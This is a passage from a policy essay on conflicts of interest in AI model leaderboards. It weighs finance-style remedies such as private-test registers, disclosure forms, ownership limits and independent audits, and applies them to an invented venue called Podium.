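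Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis and Rayan Krishnan, the chief executive of Vals AI, signed the forum's letter. Both companies publish model rankings. But the two signed in a personal capacity, and the letter covers only embedded evaluators, so neither company has promised to apply its terms to a leaderboard.

Some venues would struggle to meet the forum's conditions. Arena and Artificial Analysis sell private tests to developers. The letter would bar an embedded evaluator from selling such tests if the business were significant. Google owns Kaggle, so Kaggle would fail AEF-1's control test whenever it ranked a Gemini model.

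## Which of finance's rules would suit AI leaderboards?

A public register of private tests would probably do the most good for its cost. Readers can't judge a leading score without knowing how many variants the developer tried, and the venue already has that number. A standard conflict-of-interest form would also be cheap. An outside audit would cost more, but without one nobody could tell whether the register and the form were accurate. Strict limits on ownership and income suit leaderboards less well, because many venues are young companies with few other sources of money.

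No regulator supervises leaderboards, so venues would have to adopt these rules voluntarily or because their investors and customers insisted on them. Laws against false advertising would give a venue's public promises some legal force.

### Keeping sales away from the ranking

A venue that sells private tests could bar its sales staff from deciding how it samples, scores or retires models. It could also hide each developer's results from employees who don't need them. These rules would make it harder for staff to favour a good customer or warn one developer about a coming change to the ranking. They would not stop a developer from testing many variants and releasing the best, because it needs only its own results to do that.

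ITG's secret trading desk saw customers' orders despite written memos requiring separation, so a venue should enforce the separation in its software. A company with about 20 employees, like Artificial Analysis, may be too small to separate the two jobs. It could instead publish its rules for each decision in advance and record every exception.

Separating private-test votes from public ones is easier. When a venue ranks a newly released model, it can discard the votes from private tests and start again, so that any luck in the private score doesn't carry over to the public one. The first public score would then come later or be less certain.

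Credit rating agencies may not rate a customer that supplies 10% or more of their revenue. A new leaderboard would break that limit with its first sale. A more practical rule would require venues to name any developer that supplies more than 10% of their revenue, so that readers know which developers' departure would hurt the venue financially.

### Limits on ownership

A limit on the stake a developer can hold would prevent it from controlling a venue that ranks its rivals. The limit would have had little effect on Arena's latest funding round. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* names mostly venture capital funds as investors, though it also lists the investment arms of Dell and Salesforce, which builds some AI models. By contrast, a limit of 10% or 20% would have blocked Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI.

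A venue can write such a limit into its charter, as the New York Stock Exchange's parent company did, and shareholders could then enforce it without a regulator. But extending the limit to funds that own parts of both a venue and a developer could exclude many of the investors who know the industry best. Disclosing the size of those funds' stakes seems enough, because their influence on rankings is less direct.

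If a developer owns the venue outright, someone else could score the developer's models. Google's Kaggle, for example, could give its questions and testing code to an outside organisation, which would run Gemini and publish the result. The outsider should also run a few rival models, because small differences in setup can change a score. This works for a fixed test, though it requires some extra computing. On a leaderboard based on votes, the outsider would have to inspect the voting records instead.

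### A standard public form

Dark pools must answer the same public questions about their conflicts of interest, which lets customers compare them. A form for leaderboards could ask for:

- every owner of 5% or more, and any stake that owner has in a developer;
- every developer that paid the venue in the past year, with its approximate share of revenue;
- the prompts, votes and other data that each paid service includes;
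- any difference between developers in exposure, number of tests or notice of changes;
- the staff and suppliers who can see private results;
- anyone outside the venue who wrote or advised on its tests.

The form would make these arrangements harder to hide, but it would not prevent any of them. The AI Evaluator Forum could write it as a companion to AEF-1, its standard for evaluators. Kalshi and Polymarket could require it before offering bets that pay out based on a venue's ranking.

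Few ordinary readers would study a full conflict-of-interest disclosure. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that people outside language technology may lack the expertise to judge how a benchmark works, even though they use rankings to choose models. The most important disclosures should therefore appear beside the scores, for example as a note that the leading developer is also a customer of the leaderboard's operator, and the rest could be published for rivals and journalists to read.

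### A register of private tests

Under this rule, a venue would record the developer's name and a label for the variant before each private test began. When the developer released a model, the venue would publish the number of variants tested. It would publish the variants' scores later, perhaps after six months, when they would reveal less about the developer's plans.

In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose that each claim that one model beats another be published with a safety margin, which is the number of forged votes the claim could withstand. In their example, choosing the best of 27 variants reduces the margin by about 35 votes. Doubling the number of variants reduces it by only about seven more, because the reduction grows with the logarithm of that number. They calculated margins of about 1,300 to 2,000 votes for clearly separated models on Arena, but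 only about 200 for the closest pair they tracked. Private testing by itself would therefore seldom cast doubt on a large lead, but it could matter for a narrow one.

Yang and Chen (2026) identify two problems with disclosing only the number of variants tested, in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Variants of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them may offer only as many chances of a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated models. A developer may also see the first results and then build more variants to suit the test. Yang and Chen would have venues ask for a record of how the developer fixed its list of variants before seeing any results. Publishing all the scores would also help, since readers could see how much the variants differed.

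The venue could run the register without anyone's permission by making registration a condition of its private tests. To stop anyone from quietly deleting a bad result, it could use cryptographic commitments, which *TRUST* (2026) proposes for leaderboards. A commitment is a code published in advance that reveals nothing about an entry but no longer matches the entry if someone changes it. Commitments cannot expose tests that the venue never registered or that the developer ran on its own computers.

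### An audit the venue cannot control

An auditor would need complete records of which models the venue showed, when it removed them, and which private tests it ran. The records could leave out users' conversations to protect their privacy, but they should include every vote, because outsiders can also rig a ranking. When Khosravi and Huo added a burst of 400 forged votes to replays of real Arena data, the usual error ranges supported the wrong order almost every time.

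The best evidence on how to choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants that had to hire their own pollution auditors. Under the old system, plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to measure the pollution properly, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. This happened even though an audit firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports.

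The researchers chose half of the plants at random, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Another team repeated a fifth of the readings on surprise visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The share of false passes was 80% lower at these plants, which also cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the main problem was their incentives.

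The researchers introduced these changes together and could not measure each one's effect separately. A leaderboard could adopt all of them. An outside body would choose the auditor for a fixed term, so the venue could not dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. The auditor would repeat a random sample of scores through accounts not in its name. Live votes cannot be repeated in the same way, so the auditor would recalculate those ratings from the records.

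The auditor should also decide what counts as suspicious. The New York Stock Exchange set its own alert thresholds and missed many illegal trades. But Xu and colleagues found that luck inflates top scores even without private testing, so an auditor that treated every later drop in a leader's score as suspicious would accuse honest venues. A better test is whether paying customers' scores fall further than other developers' scores.

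Even a good audit of a venue cannot show what a developer trained on. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine setups on a leaderboard for AI agents and checked each for three kinds of leak: answers in the training data, answers the agent could look up during the test, and answers exposed by the testing software. They could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 cases, and they confirmed incidents in four of the nine setups. They did not show that the leaks had raised scores.

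The most detailed proposal for independent AI auditing, *Frontier AI Auditing*, concerns developers' safety and security, not rankings. It recommends standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also proposes a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The same body could also accredit leaderboard auditors. Auditing a leaderboard should be easier than auditing safety, because it would require the venue's records rather than a developer's most valuable secrets.

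### The rules applied to an invented venue

Suppose a venue called Podium ranks models by users' votes and earns $20 million a year. Three developers pay it for private tests: Alder pays $6 million, Birch $3 million and Cedar $1 million. Businesses that subscribe to Podium's reports pay the other $10 million. Alder also owns 15% of Podium. A fourth developer, Dogwood, pays nothing and doesn't test its models privately.

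All four developers are equally good, and their variants average 1,500 points. As in the earlier worked example, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and chance adds an error of 10. Each customer releases its highest-scoring variant.

| Developer | Share of Podium's revenue | Variants tested | Expected private score of the released model | Expected score after many fresh votes |
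|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30% | 10 | 1,528 | 1,519 |
| Birch | 15% | 5 | 1,521 | 1,515 |
| Cedar | 5% | 2 | 1,510 | 1,507 |
| Dogwood | 0% | 0 | None | 1,500 |

Podium has not altered any votes, yet on average its ranking matches the order of how much the developers pay. Suppose it also favours Alder in two ways. It shows Alder's new model in 20% of votes and Dogwood's in 5%, which gives Alder more prompts to learn from. A salesperson also tells Alder two months early that Podium will open a coding leaderboard.

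| Rule | What it would reveal or prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales staff kept away from the ranking | The early warning, if software hides the plans | Alder's ten tests |
| Developers may own at most 10% | Alder would have to sell a third of its stake | Alder's payments |
| No developer may supply 10% of revenue | Podium's dependence on Alder and Birch | The favours to Alder |
| Public form | Alder's stake and all three customers | The favours, if Podium lied about them |
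| Register of private tests | The ten, five and two variants | The extra exposure |
| Outside audit | The extra exposure and any unregistered tests | What Alder trained on |

The limit on revenue would be the most expensive rule. If neither Alder nor Birch could provide more than a tenth of Podium's revenue, Podium could accept at most about $1.4 million from each, and its income would fall by about 31%. A 20% ownership limit, like the one for brokers that own exchanges, would not affect Alder.

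None of these rules would change the order of the four developers, though readers could find the reason for it in the register. To change the order, Podium would have to give every developer the same number of tests, including those that don't pay. If each tested two variants, all four would have an expected score of 1,507. Singh and colleagues recommend setting such a limit per developer rather than per type of model, because outsiders cannot check what type of model a developer is running on its own computers. A limit would also reduce differences in access to data. When Cohere went from one private variant on Arena to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

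### Would the rules do more harm than good?

Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, which benefits users. That is a good argument against banning private tests or setting a very low limit on them, but not against a register, which would let developers test as much as they do now.

Strict rules could also make venues lose money and early access to models. Arena's annualised revenue of $100 million comes from its paid evaluation service, so a ban on selling to developers could be very damaging. A register should cost much less, because developers that pay for useful feedback would still get it. If some left because readers could see how many variants they had tested, their leaving would indicate how much they valued the secrecy. But a developer could take its unreleased models to a venue with no register, much as bond issuers can look for a more lenient rating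 agency. A register would therefore work better if several large venues adopted it together.

Readers can already compare several rankings, and a model that leads only one of them deserves some suspicion. But small biases are hard to spot this way, because unbiased rankings also disagree by chance. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used fixed tests. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher model was better, even without accounting for private testing. Comparing rankings also doesn't help if a developer tests many variants on every venue.

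Arena says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Outsiders have learned a lot from that data, but it has large gaps. Khosravi and Huo, writing in October 2026, used a public file of Arena votes that ended in August 2024. The public data also left out private tests, so it cannot show how Arena treats unreleased models. Arena's policy guarantees only that at least 20% of votes compare two public models, so up to 80% could involve an unreleased one.

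The objection with the most experimental support is that disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the guessers'.

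*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) found the same pattern with house prices. It also found that people considered misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. A venue's staff might likewise feel that a public disclosure form had given readers fair warning, and become less careful.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers could win a prize by persuading people to choose the worse of two lotteries. Of the people who received this bad advice, 52% followed it when they did not know about the prize, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Those told about the prize trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing it. The effect was much weaker when they learned of the conflict privately from someone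 other than the adviser. People reading a leaderboard do not deal with its staff in person, so this problem should seldom arise.

It is less clear how far the other results apply to leaderboards. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a leaderboard competes for both developers' money and readers' trust. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure works, and argue that disclosure tends to work when the experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

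These experiments are a good reason not to rely on the form alone. Participants learned that an adviser had a conflict, but not how far it had distorted the advice. A register would give readers a number they could use to correct a score. An audit would also make exaggeration riskier for the venue, even if its staff felt that disclosure had excused them.

### Who else could pay?

Developers could pay into a shared fund, in proportion to their size, and an independent body could distribute the money to venues. No venue would then depend on one customer. But developers can share interests, so they should not control the body. A law or firm contract would also need to require the payments, so that a developer couldn't stop paying after a bad result.

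Governments could pay for rankings as a public service. This would suit fixed tests with secret questions, which are expensive to write and lose value if the venue sells access to them. But a government may want its own country's developers to do well, and a venue that relied on yearly grants could lose them for political reasons.

A venue that sold subscriptions to businesses that buy AI would have customers who want accurate scores. But if only subscribers could see the scores, the public would lose a free service, and small firms would have to choose models with less information. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by keeping its ranking free and selling its reports to subscribers.

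*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that insurers could pay for audits, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. This makes sense for safety audits, but insurers have little reason to care which model writes better code. The paper does not recommend any one way to pay for audits, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

A venue could keep its current income and change only who pays the auditor. For example, a 1% charge on Arena's sales would raise about $1 million a year at their June 2026 level. If an outside body held the money and chose the auditor, Arena could keep selling private tests without being the auditor's customer.
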